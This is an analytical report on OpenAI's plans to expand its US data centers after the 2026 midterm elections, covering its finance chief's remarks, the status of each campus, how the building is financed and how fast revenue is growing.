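# OpenAI's Data Center Expansion After the 2026 US Midterm Elections

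## What OpenAI's finance chief said three days after the election

OpenAI plans to run its products in many more large data centers in the United States. On 6 November 2026, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the company would keep investing in computing capacity. Three days earlier, Democrats had swept the US midterm elections, and local voters had gone against data centers on 40 of 41 ballot measures. Friar did not think the result changed much for OpenAI.

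Friar was speaking at Citi's leadership summit for technology, media and telecommunications companies in Pebble Beach, California, according to 钛媒体's *选举结果不改OpenAI扩张计划*, a news flash from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost. Sara Eisen of CNBC interviewed her. *OpenAI Hears Voters’ Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers, Vows to Build More* (Landymore, 2026), an openly hostile article on the technology site Futurism, has the longest run of her answers in English. Friar said the midterms made her think about "how do we keep investing to meet that customer demand". She said OpenAI had started early by forming relationships with all of the hyperscalers (the very large cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, that build and rent out data centers), and would have to keep raising capital. If the elections meant more attention to data centers and the places around them, the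 company would keep going into those communities and building trust. She called the demand for AI real and thought that anyone who disputed it had "a losing argument". OpenAI would keep up its relationships with communities, she added, "so we can get the compute we need".

Americans voted on Tuesday 3 November. On Thursday 5 November, US stocks lost about $2.5 trillion in value. Reuters' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* (2026) attributes the loss to fear that the Democratic victories would slow data center construction. OpenAI published new commitments to host communities the same day, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Friar's interview followed on Friday.

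Fear of the new politicians was probably only part of what moved the market. 财联社's *AI基建遇上民意阻力 OpenAI财务官仍坚称需求真实存在* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press, also lists higher borrowing costs and worry about the industry's debts, alongside public hostility. OpenAI maintains that it was preparing its commitments before the vote, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. *Sarah Friar*, an AI-assisted profile on the site CEOInterviews.AI, offers some support for this. It describes her giving a speech in Georgia in October about a proposed $20 billion campus in Effingham County and announcing a $2 million grant towards a park there. OpenAI was therefore already courting host communities before the election, even if the election made this more urgent.

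### Her words and the headlines

Reuters used the phrase "press ahead" in its headline and opening sentence, and Landymore used "vowed." Neither expression appears in the remarks that the two outlets quote, which also do not mention an expansion plan. Friar spoke of investing, raising capital, relationships and compute. Reuters' summary is a natural one, and parts of the interview that it did not quote may support it, but it is more definite than the quotations. A company can keep investing to meet demand by building its own campuses, renting capacity from a hyperscaler, or going abroad, and the quoted remarks are consistent with any of these.

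Friar's view that the elections would not bring major change also comes secondhand, from a paraphrase by Cailian Press. It appears to conflict with CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026), in which technology analysts expected Democratic wins in several governors' races to slow data center development across the country. The two forecasts could both be right, because the analysts were talking about the whole industry and Friar about one company. A large customer with early contracts might get its capacity while smaller rivals wait, but nothing in Friar's reported remarks shows that OpenAI is in that position.

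Landymore complains, with some justification, that Friar answered a question about voters by talking about customers. Demand for AI is good evidence that OpenAI could sell the output of another data center, but it doesn't show that a county will allow one to be built. Someone can use ChatGPT every day and still vote against a data center nearby. Pre-election polls cited by Cailian Press are consistent with this: a little over 40% of American voters opposed new data centers in the country, and over 70% opposed them near their own communities. But Landymore goes too far in suggesting that Friar dismissed the voters altogether. She acknowledged that communities matter, and described their trust, perhaps candidly, as something OpenAI needs in order to get compute.

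Reports of the interview include no list of sites, number of gigawatts, timetable or account of what would make OpenAI slow down, so an outsider can check very little. Friar's statement would still be true if OpenAI halved its plans for the next three years and spent the remaining half. It would also be true if OpenAI lost any particular campus, since she named none. With a list of sites, readers could see which officials have to agree, and with a timetable, they could tell in a year whether the company had fallen behind.

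### Why an AI company needs data centers

Friar said OpenAI needs compute, the industry's word for computing capacity. This consists mainly of specialised chips that carry out enormous numbers of calculations in parallel. The chips need a data center to power and cool them and to connect them to one another and the outside world. OpenAI uses data centers both to make its models and to run them for customers.

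Making a model is called training. Engineers feed text and other data through the model, and the chips calculate how far off its predictions are. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. For a large model, this process repeats for weeks or months. Thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange results, so a big training run needs them close together or joined by very fast connections. This is one reason for putting so much equipment on a single site.

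Running the finished model is called serving, or inference. Chips compute each answer piece by piece, and each new question requires new computation. The load therefore grows with the number of customers and with what they ask for. A program that works on a task for hours uses far more computation than a short reply. A company can spread this work across many sites more easily than it can spread a training run, though it still needs the chips and the power.

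Friar's appeal to customer demand applies directly to the computing used to serve customers. It applies less directly to training, which OpenAI must pay for before anyone can buy the result, in the belief that a better model will find customers. In explaining why it was taking capacity at Ports Pike, a campus that the developer SB Energy will build, OpenAI cited both its long-term needs for training the most advanced models and growing demand for its products. The company's statement of 5 November argues more broadly that more capacity in the United States can lower the cost of AI, make it available to more people and keep the country at the front of the technology. Strong sales today support only part of that argument. A community that accepts what OpenAI says about demand could still ask how much of a proposed campus would serve customers and how much would be used for training.

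### What one gigawatt means

Developers usually describe these sites by their electric power, because power often limits how many chips a site can run. The unit is the gigawatt (GW), which equals 1,000 megawatts (MW). It measures a rate, the electricity that a site can draw at a given moment. To find how much energy the site uses over a year, one multiplies the rate by the hours in the year and by the share of its capacity that it uses on average. With that share at 80%, the sum for a site of one gigawatt is:

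1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 7,008,000 megawatt-hours, or about 7 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The 80% load is an assumption. Sites run below full load because some chips sit idle, some equipment is always under repair, and operators keep some capacity in reserve. The same site would use 8.8 TWh a year at full load and 5.3 TWh at 60%. Companies also count gigawatts differently, since some include only the computers and others include cooling and everything else on the site.

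The average US residential customer used 863 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month in 2024, or 10,356 a year, according to *2024 Average Monthly Bill* from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. Seven terawatt-hours would cover about 677,000 such customers, just under 0.5 percent of the country's 143 million. An older round figure of 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, from EIA's *Energy use in homes*, gives about 667,000, so the choice of national average makes little difference.

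The number of homes that use as much electricity as the campus depends heavily on the state. Homes in Texas use more than twice as much electricity as homes in California, which has a milder coast and much higher electricity prices. The same campus therefore uses as much as about 533,000 Texan homes or 1.16 million Californian ones, so a developer and an opponent can quote very different numbers without either being wrong. All the homes in New Mexico together used about 7.3 TWh in 2024, only slightly more than this hypothetical site would use in a year.

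The comparison covers energy use over a year. It does not show whether the local grid can carry the site's average draw of 800 megawatts on top of existing demand, or what the neighbours will pay.

### What the statement commits OpenAI to

Friar's remarks on investment carry more weight than a spokesman's would because a chief financial officer is responsible for a company's accounts and its dealings with lenders and investors. But OpenAI is still private, so investors cannot compare her remarks with published quarterly results, as they could at a listed company. In April, as Fortune (2026) recounts, Friar told the Associated Press that OpenAI already acted "with the good hygiene of a public company", for instance in how it measured revenue. She added that once a company is public, people check its balance sheet and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, governs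 it. OpenAI largely lacks those checks now. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), published on 1 May, she rejected concerns about missed internal targets, while the company declined to disclose its revenue. On 6 November she told CNBC that the business had grown 70% in a quarter, and outsiders again mostly had to rely on her word.

On 8 June, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent the regulator a draft S-1, the registration statement a company needs before it sells shares to the public. An S-1 contains accounts and a section on the risks to the business. Under the confidential procedure, the SEC's staff can review the draft before the public sees it. So OpenAI may well have told the regulator what could go wrong with its data center plans, but residents of the host counties cannot yet read the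 draft.

US securities law puts some limits on what Friar can say. It forbids fraud in both private and public share sales, and it restricts how a company may promote an offering before registration. OpenAI made its June announcement under Rule 135, which lets a company give limited notice of a planned offering without the notice counting as an offer to sell. These rules mainly restrict false statements of fact and sales talk. Friar's statement that the company will keep investing expresses an intention. If she meant it when she said it, OpenAI can change course the following month without having deceived anybody, and neither CNBC's viewers nor the host towns have a contract to enforce.

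Friar has revised a remark on this subject before. At a Wall Street Journal technology conference in November 2025, she spoke in favour of a government guarantee, or "backstop", that would make it cheaper to finance chips and data centers. Late the same day she wrote on social media that OpenAI was not seeking one and that her choice of word had muddied the point, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*. Whether that was a clarification or a retreat, the interview was a poor guide to the company's position after the correction.

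Friar also told CNBC that OpenAI was raising money, and she resisted the suggestion that it had scaled back its ambitions. According to Cailian Press, she said a good finance chief raises capital when she can. That evening Deutscher (2026) reported new money coming in, in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Yet the round was still open on 1 December, with a target below September's, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Friar had told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. By December, the listing was due in the first half of 2027. None of this makes her statement insincere, but it is weak evidence, because an executive in the middle of a funding round would say that demand is strong and investment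 will continue if she were entirely confident, and very likely if she were worried too.

Leases are stronger evidence than interviews because they create obligations. At Ports Pike, OpenAI has taken a 20-year lease on a data center that SB Energy will own and operate. OpenAI will begin paying only as finished capacity becomes available, using revenue and money from investors. Its capacity there still depends on SB Energy building the data center.

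## Where OpenAI's computing capacity comes from

OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it runs on. It rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, mostly on contracts that last several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. When OpenAI announces a new campus, another company has usually agreed to build it and OpenAI has agreed to use it. The value of such an agreement depends on how far construction has progressed and who bears the loss if it stops.

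### From a signed contract to working chips

The first large campus that partners built for OpenAI is in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe, a data center developer, constructed the buildings, and Oracle supplied the chips, which it still owns. Once Oracle has installed the racks (the cabinets that hold the chips) in a building, it hands them over to OpenAI, which pays to use them under contract. On-site gas turbines and the local grid provide the electricity.

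The first building at Abilene took sixteen months, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. Land clearing began at the end of May 2024, the first racks arrived in June 2025, and the building was fully running around the end of September. Each of the eight buildings can supply 103 MW to its computers. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that the third and fourth buildings were still not online in June 2026, although building permits indicate that OpenAI's partner Crusoe planned to finish them in March. Amazon started a campus in Indiana for OpenAI's rival Anthropic at about the same time as Crusoe started Abilene, and by March 2026 that campus had passed 1 GW, five times what Abilene had. Since Anthropic also relied on a partner, such reliance can't fully explain Abilene's delays.

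Any of these steps can hold up the rest. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, recently put supply at about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张's September report in Chinese, *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. Broadcom, which is making OpenAI's first custom chip, plans to deploy 1.3 GW of it in its 2027 financial year, but has warned that land, power and building shells will determine when the capacity arrives. Voters and local officials have a good deal of influence over land and buildings but little over the supply of chips.

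### Renting, reserving and owning

The simplest way for OpenAI to get capacity is to rent it from cloud companies. It has promised to spend an additional $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, with no published timetable, and $138 billion on Amazon's over eight years, which includes 2 GW of Amazon's own Trainium chips. It kept making such deals after the election. On 16 November, Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that the cloud company TensorWave would supply OpenAI with 457 MW of capacity over six years, using chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. When OpenAI rents, the cloud company finds the site, and people nearby may never connect the building with OpenAI. Rented capacity still needs buildings, so a general halt on new data centers could affect it as well.

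Partners build and own most of the campuses that OpenAI has named publicly. Seetharaman (2026) explains in *OpenAI kicks off charm offensive to change voters’ view of data centers* that Oracle and others own much of this infrastructure and dedicate its capacity to OpenAI. A single campus can involve several partners. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, STACK Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing a campus called Project Jupiter. Oracle has reportedly leased it for 18 years, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture*, and will own the chips that OpenAI uses there.

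The arrangement at Ports Pike, the campus in Pike County, Ohio, is more direct because SB Energy will lease the data center to OpenAI itself. In January, OpenAI and SB Energy's parent, SoftBank, agreed to invest $500 million each in SB Energy, according to w.media's *OpenAI partners with SB Energy to build large-scale AI data center infrastructure* (2026). At the same time, OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and run a campus in Milam County, Texas.

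Project Camellia in Effingham County, Georgia, is the first data center whose design and development OpenAI will lead, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Plans 3.2GW Georgia Data Center as AI Infrastructure Spending Surges* (2026). OpenAI is also contracting for the electricity directly with the utility, Georgia Power, according to OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026).

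The commitments that OpenAI published on 5 November apply to future campuses that it owns and operates, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) notes. Host communities therefore can't assume that the commitments cover a campus that Oracle or SB Energy owns, even if OpenAI is the only customer there.

### Ten gigawatts, then thirty

OpenAI announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. Its July announcement, *Stargate advances with partnership with Oracle*, describes the commitment as investing $500 billion in 10 GW of American infrastructure over four years. It also announced an agreement with Oracle for a further 4.5 GW, which brought the capacity "under development" to more than 5 GW. In September, OpenAI named five more sites. A Michigan campus announced in October brought planned capacity to more than 8 GW and planned investment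 to more than $450 billion, according to Techzine's *OpenAI and Oracle aim for 1 gigawatt+ Stargate data center*.

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced on 29 April 2026 that the company had already passed 10 GW, after adding more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. By then OpenAI described its original commitment as "securing" 10 GW by 2029. Securing capacity is easier than investing in it or building it, because it only takes a contract. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* points out that the 3 GW included the 2 GW from Amazon. OpenAI therefore reached the mark partly by renting from a cloud company, which is a sensible way to get compute. It had not built 10 GW of new Stargate campuses, although the January 2025 announcement could be taken to mean that it would.

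OpenAI's latest target is 30 GW by 2030. It gave investors this figure in a memo in early April and predicted that its capacity would reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year, Quartz (2026) reported. By the time of the memo, OpenAI had identified more than 8 GW, and a source familiar with the plans said another 14 GW was in sight, according to taekim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. That left about 8 GW of the target still to find.

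OpenAI has since signed for roughly 8 GW in Pike County, Ohio, and 3.2 GW in Effingham County, Georgia. With April's 10 GW, that makes about 21 GW. The total is rough because the Ohio figure covers only the computers' power, while the Georgia figure is the power that the utility will deliver. Neither campus is due to be complete until 2032, so even if both keep to schedule, some of their capacity will come too late for the 2030 target. OpenAI will need to find more elsewhere or build faster.

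### How much is running

Some of the gigawatts OpenAI has secured may be at sites where building hasn't started, and those under construction can't yet serve ChatGPT users. Only operating gigawatts, with chips installed and switched on, provide computing capacity, and OpenAI has far fewer of these than its announcements might suggest.

By OpenAI's own count, its total computing capacity was 0.2 GW when 2023 ended. It tripled to 0.6 GW over the following year and had reached 1.9 GW by the close of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these figures most likely refer to IT power, the maximum draw of the computing equipment without the cooling. It checked the 2025 figure in two ways. It first used the power figure and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. It then used OpenAI's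 reported cloud spending and the going rental price of chips, which gave an estimate of 1.64 million. The methods share some assumptions about the market but start from different numbers, so their close agreement makes it unlikely that OpenAI exaggerated much.

No comparable total exists for November 2026, but we can estimate a minimum from the growth at Abilene. The site had about 206 MW of IT power running at the end of 2025. On 10 September, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 618 MW. If OpenAI kept everything else it was renting, it had at least 2.3 GW by then. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings were running by 1 November, which would bring Abilene to 824 MW and OpenAI's minimum to about 2.5 GW.

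The estimate for those two buildings is less certain than the rest. Epoch AI based it on their progress relative to the third building, whose starting date it also had to estimate. Epoch AI has counted capacity at Abilene too early before. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the campus at 0.6 GW in operation on 17 April, but Epoch AI cut the figure to 0.3 GW six days later because two buildings that had looked complete from above were not yet working. Oracle was still calling the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November, so part of the last 206 MW may not have been available on election day.

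The true total is probably well above the floor, because OpenAI has also been renting elsewhere. It committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If capacity grew as fast as spending, OpenAI would end the year with about 5.7 GW. It would then need to almost double its capacity in a few months to reach even 10 GW by April 2027, as it told investors it expected to. According to the same research, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve customers.

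### The American sites

The table gives power for the whole facility, including cooling, because that is what a grid or an on-site plant has to supply. Epoch AI estimates that this is 20–50% higher than IT power alone. At Abilene, 824 MW of IT power corresponds to about 1.2 GW for the campus. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI's April survey. For Pike County, where OpenAI will take 8 GW of IT power, the table uses the 10 GW campus figure from *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

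| Site | Builder | Owner | Planned power | Stage at the vote | Latest dated news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle (chips) | 1.2 GW | Operating; last two of eight buildings unconfirmed | 20 Nov: Oracle calls the campus nearly complete |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle (chips) | 2.0 GW | Under construction | 20 Nov: Oracle reports full permits and racks due within weeks |
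| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank (chips) | 1.2 GW | Under construction | 3 Nov: Texas elects a governor who promised to pause new permits |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK and BorderPlex | Oracle (chips) | 2.2 GW | Under construction | Late Oct: frame of first building reaches full height |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle (chips) | 1.4 GW | Under construction | June: first equipment due in second half of 2027 |
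| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle (chips) | 1.3 GW | Under construction | Sept: Oracle and Vantage start a local advertising campaign |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank (chips) | Under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared by April | 3 Nov: Ohio elects a governor who promised to pause new permits |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy (data center) | 10 GW | Lease signed; permits and financing still needed | 3 Nov: as for Lordstown |
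| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI | OpenAI | 3.2 GW | Power contract; design not final in July | 3 Nov: Georgia elects a governor who promised to pause new permits |

OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) also lists a campus that Microsoft is building in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, as one of OpenAI's sites, but does not give the campus's size.

**Texas.** The best news after the midterms came from the Shackelford County campus, about 20 km from Abilene. Oracle expects to hand over racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there within weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). This is much earlier than Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* suggested in July. Epoch AI estimated that the first building would start running in August 2027, allowing six months for installation after the February completion date in a state filing.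 If Oracle is right, and installation takes three months as it did at Abilene, the building could be running by spring 2027. Oracle was trying to reassure investors when it gave its date, so the date warrants some caution. The first building will supply only 140 MW of the planned 1,400 MW of IT power, and Epoch AI does not expect the tenth building until November 2028.

By March, SB Energy had put up the steel frame and part of the roof of its first Milam County building, and regulatory filings indicated delivery by October. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* reported that no computers were running there in July and estimated that the whole site would be completed at the end of 2028. Epoch AI deliberately chose a late date because delays are more common than early finishes.

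**New Mexico.** County officials approved Project Jupiter in September 2025 after months of local opposition. At the time, Bisnow reported that delivery was expected in 2026. According to Baxtel, a data center directory, builders didn't finish the frame of the first building until late October 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* now estimates completion at the end of 2028.

Power may be the harder part. The campus is to generate its own, with up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which turn fuel into electricity without burning it. Bloomberg's *Oracle Agrees to Buy Power From Bloom for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Oracle has agreed to buy as much as 2.8 GW of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for its data centers, but had contracted only 1.2 GW of that by April. According to IntuitionLabs, Oracle issued a force majeure notice on the project in September, citing possible power delays,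 while maintaining that the work was on schedule. A force majeure clause excuses a company for failing to meet a contract because of events outside its control. The notice, which came well before the election, suggests that Oracle wanted protection in case the campus was late, though it doesn't prove that it will be.

The Michigan and Wisconsin campuses both draw power from the grid and should start receiving computing equipment in the second half of 2027, according to The Next Platform's *While Oracle Will Rake in Big Bucks on AI*. Epoch AI found foundation work under way at both sites by the spring and noted local opposition to the Michigan campus. In September, Oracle and Vantage launched an advertising campaign to tell residents about the Wisconsin project, in Port Washington, according to Oracle's *AI Data Centers*. The campaign suggests that some residents there object to the project.

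**Ohio.** Lordstown has banned future data centers, but OpenAI's site there is mainly a server factory, and the company would lose little if the small data center attached to it were never built. The Pike County site is by far the largest in the table. Its first 800 MW should arrive in 2028 and can largely use equipment that the local utility, AEP, already has. The remaining nine-tenths or so needs new power plants, including gas-fired ones, and new transmission lines. This construction will need its own approvals.

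**Georgia.** The dispute in Effingham County is mostly over how the project came about. Effingham Herald's *How OpenAI's Effingham Data Center Moved Forward Without Public Input* traces the project through years of land deals, zoning and secrecy agreements. County commissioner Jamie DeLoach said he and his colleagues had asked hard questions about the environment and other matters, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Both accounts may well be true, since officials can question a developer closely without letting the public listen. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios in July that companies would only get approvals "if you're actually doing right by these communities". On 5 November, after the early stages of the Effingham project, OpenAI gave up using non-disclosure agreements with public officials in discussions of future sites.

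Part of the Georgia plan was in place before the midterms. In December 2025, the state's utility commission approved an expansion of nearly 10 GW in Georgia Power's generating capacity, about 80% of it for data centers, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI plans 20B data center in Effingham County*. OpenAI's contract equals about a third of the expansion.

### What was under way when the vote came

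Every site in the table had an agreement behind it before 3 November. If the test is whether OpenAI had secured the capacity, the election came too late to matter. The picture changes if one asks where builders were already at work. Leaving out Lordstown, which is small and whose future is unclear:

| Position on 3 November 2026 | Sites | Planned power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating or nearly so | Abilene | 1.2 GW | 5% |
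| Under construction | Shackelford, Milam, Doña Ana, Saline, Port Washington | 8.1 GW | 36% |
| Under contract, with major approvals or design still to come | Pike, Effingham | 13.2 GW | 59% |

About two-fifths of the planned power was therefore built or being built. This figure is somewhat rough, because a campus under construction may still need permission for a later building, a power plant or a water connection. Oracle has described only Shackelford as fully permitted. Effingham County, counted among the sites not under construction, already has some of its zoning and a power contract. Reclassifying the doubtful sites wouldn't change the main point, because Pike County alone is larger than all the sites under construction together.

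All of the 13.2 GW is in Ohio and Georgia. Seetharaman reports that both states have just elected governors who promised to pause new data center permits and tighten construction rules. Texas did too, but OpenAI's partners there have finished building or are well into construction, and a pause on new permits would normally affect a campus less if it already has its permits. The election therefore threatens OpenAI's capacity at the end of the decade much more than its capacity over the next two years. That would help explain why Friar sounded so relaxed about the result. It also means that uninterrupted growth in 2027 and 2028 would not rule out an effect from the vote.

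### What OpenAI could drop or move

OpenAI has dropped or paused planned projects before. It had planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, then decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site with Crusoe. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway. The Abilene expansion was easy to drop because it was still only an option, which Oracle's (2025) fact sheet had called "potential," and because another buyer wanted the land. In April, OpenAI said it works through partners partly to preserve this freedom, which it called "optionality."

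Leaving a signed contract would cost more, though outsiders can't work out how much. OpenAI didn't mention an exit fee when it announced the Pike County project. It will pay only for finished space there, so if SB Energy failed to get its permits, OpenAI would lose the capacity but owe no rent. SB Energy therefore carries much of the early risk, along with Nvidia, which is providing credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW of IT power. In Georgia, OpenAI has no developer to share the loss if it gives up the project. It would be left with the land and design costs and whatever it had promised Georgia Power.

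The Oracle contract, the largest whose price is public, is worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, or an average of $60 billion a year, according to IntuitionLabs. Oracle's reported lease in New Mexico runs for 18 years. If the two began together and OpenAI did not renew, Oracle would have to pay for the campus for another 13 years and find someone else to use it. The Next Platform argues that Oracle could do this without much difficulty, because AI chips are scarce and many customers are waiting for them. That argument is convincing if OpenAI leaves because of its own troubles, but much less so if it leaves because demand for AI has fallen, since fewer customers would then be waiting. Oracle would also be offering chips that were several years old.

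Moving a project takes time as well as money. In Epoch AI's data, large sites have typically taken two to two and a half years to go from land clearing to 1 GW. If OpenAI had abandoned a campus the day after the election and a partner had immediately started clearing land somewhere friendlier, the replacement would reach 1 GW between late 2028 and the spring of 2029. In practice it would take longer, because the partner would first have to find land, a power source and a county willing to host it.

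## How the expansion is paid for

OpenAI pays the companies that supply its computing capacity under contracts that last for years. The money comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, from businesses that use its models and, in large part, from investors. The suppliers have to buy land, buildings and chips long before they have anything to rent out, so they borrow. A long contract with OpenAI helps persuade lenders that the rent will cover the repayments. SB Energy is in this position at Ports Pike.

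Chip companies have also begun arranging credit for their customers. Broadcom has held talks about raising around $30 billion in debt to help OpenAI buy the chips the two companies are developing together, according to *The AI race may be decided by financing* (Brady, 2026). Nvidia has partnered with six finance firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for its customers' infrastructure. AMD has offered OpenAI and Meta warrants to buy up to 320 million AMD shares at a penny each.

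Some of the money OpenAI raises goes back to the companies that invested it. Early this year Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, while OpenAI added $100 billion to its cloud contract with Amazon, according to index.vn, a Vietnamese business site. Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each. These three companies, which all supply OpenAI or build for it, provided the first $110 billion of that funding round. Brady points out that General Motors and General Electric also used to finance their customers, so the practice isn't suspect in itself. But if the customer gets into trouble, a supplier that is also an investor loses money on both its unpaid bills and its shares.

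In its Financial Stability Report in late November, the Bank of England warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank also thought share prices were still "stretched" on some measures, even after falling in the autumn.

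A drop in OpenAI's revenue would take time to affect the companies building its data centers. OpenAI would first use up its cash and then perhaps ask its partners for easier terms, while the partners would still owe their own lenders the same amount. If lenders pulled back, the effect would be faster, because work would stop on campuses without financing even if ChatGPT was selling well. Falling share prices would make it harder for OpenAI to sell its shares at the price it wants and for its partners to raise money by selling theirs. These problems are likely to occur together, because bad news about OpenAI's sales makes both lenders and shareholders nervous.

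### What grew by 70%

The 70% growth Friar reported was from the second quarter to the third, and she said enterprise demand had doubled over the same period. Four days after the interview, OpenAI gave its investors a lower growth figure of almost 50%, with third-quarter revenue up from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026).

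Both numbers can be right if Friar was talking about the annualised run rate, which is the revenue of a short period, often a month, scaled up to a full year. OpenAI ended September with a run rate of about $50 billion. If that was 70% higher than at the end of June, the June figure was about $29 billion. A steady climb from $29 billion to $50 billion averages about $40 billion a year, or $10 billion for the quarter, which matches what OpenAI reported. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that OpenAI said its enterprise *run rate* had doubled in the quarter. Friar was therefore probably comparing run rates at the end of each quarter, and anyone who took her to mean revenue would have overestimated the growth by about twenty percentage points.

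OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of how much customers will use the products, based on recent usage. This method leaves room for judgement, and investors have reason to be wary because, as Brady notes, the $50 billion that OpenAI disclosed in October was about $20 billion less than the figure circulating among them a month earlier.

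Friar's percentages don't include costs or prices. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively. Usage must therefore have risen faster than revenue, and each extra unit needs computing power that OpenAI has to pay for.

Revenue then stopped growing. Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal report, put the run rate at the end of November at roughly $50 billion again, about 20% below OpenAI's internal target. Her headline incorrectly describes this as a stagnating growth rate. The Journal's sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Friar spoke eleven days before the release, so she may not have known that the quarter would disappoint.

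OpenAI's next quarterly results may show growth even if its run rate has not risen since September. If the run rate stayed at $50 billion from October to December, revenue for the quarter would be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. Revenue for the year would be about $35 billion, which is what OpenAI has forecast. The forecast for 2027 looks much harder to meet.

### Losses, cash and commitments

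OpenAI's adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. Because revenue rose faster, the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09. The adjusted third-quarter loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss that other outlets quote. Anthropic lost $567 million in the same quarter on revenue of about $17 billion, although it counts sales through its cloud partners more generously than OpenAI does.

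The best figure for the cash leaving OpenAI, as distinct from its operating loss, comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion this year, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion next year. It had over $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the Journal's report. At this year's pace, that would last almost three years.

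In April, OpenAI planned to spend as much as $600 billion on compute by 2030 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*). By July it had more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, according to Deutscher, while 박 puts them at about $750 billion through the end of the decade. If OpenAI paid the $750 billion in equal parts from 2027 to 2030, it would owe about $188 billion a year, nearly four times its present run rate. The real schedule isn't public, but it probably starts lower and rises.

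Anthropic has made similarly large commitments. Its prospectus lists almost $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, 财联社 reports. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, compared with about 19 times for OpenAI. The two companies differ much more in their losses than in their commitments, which may be why investors have treated them so differently.

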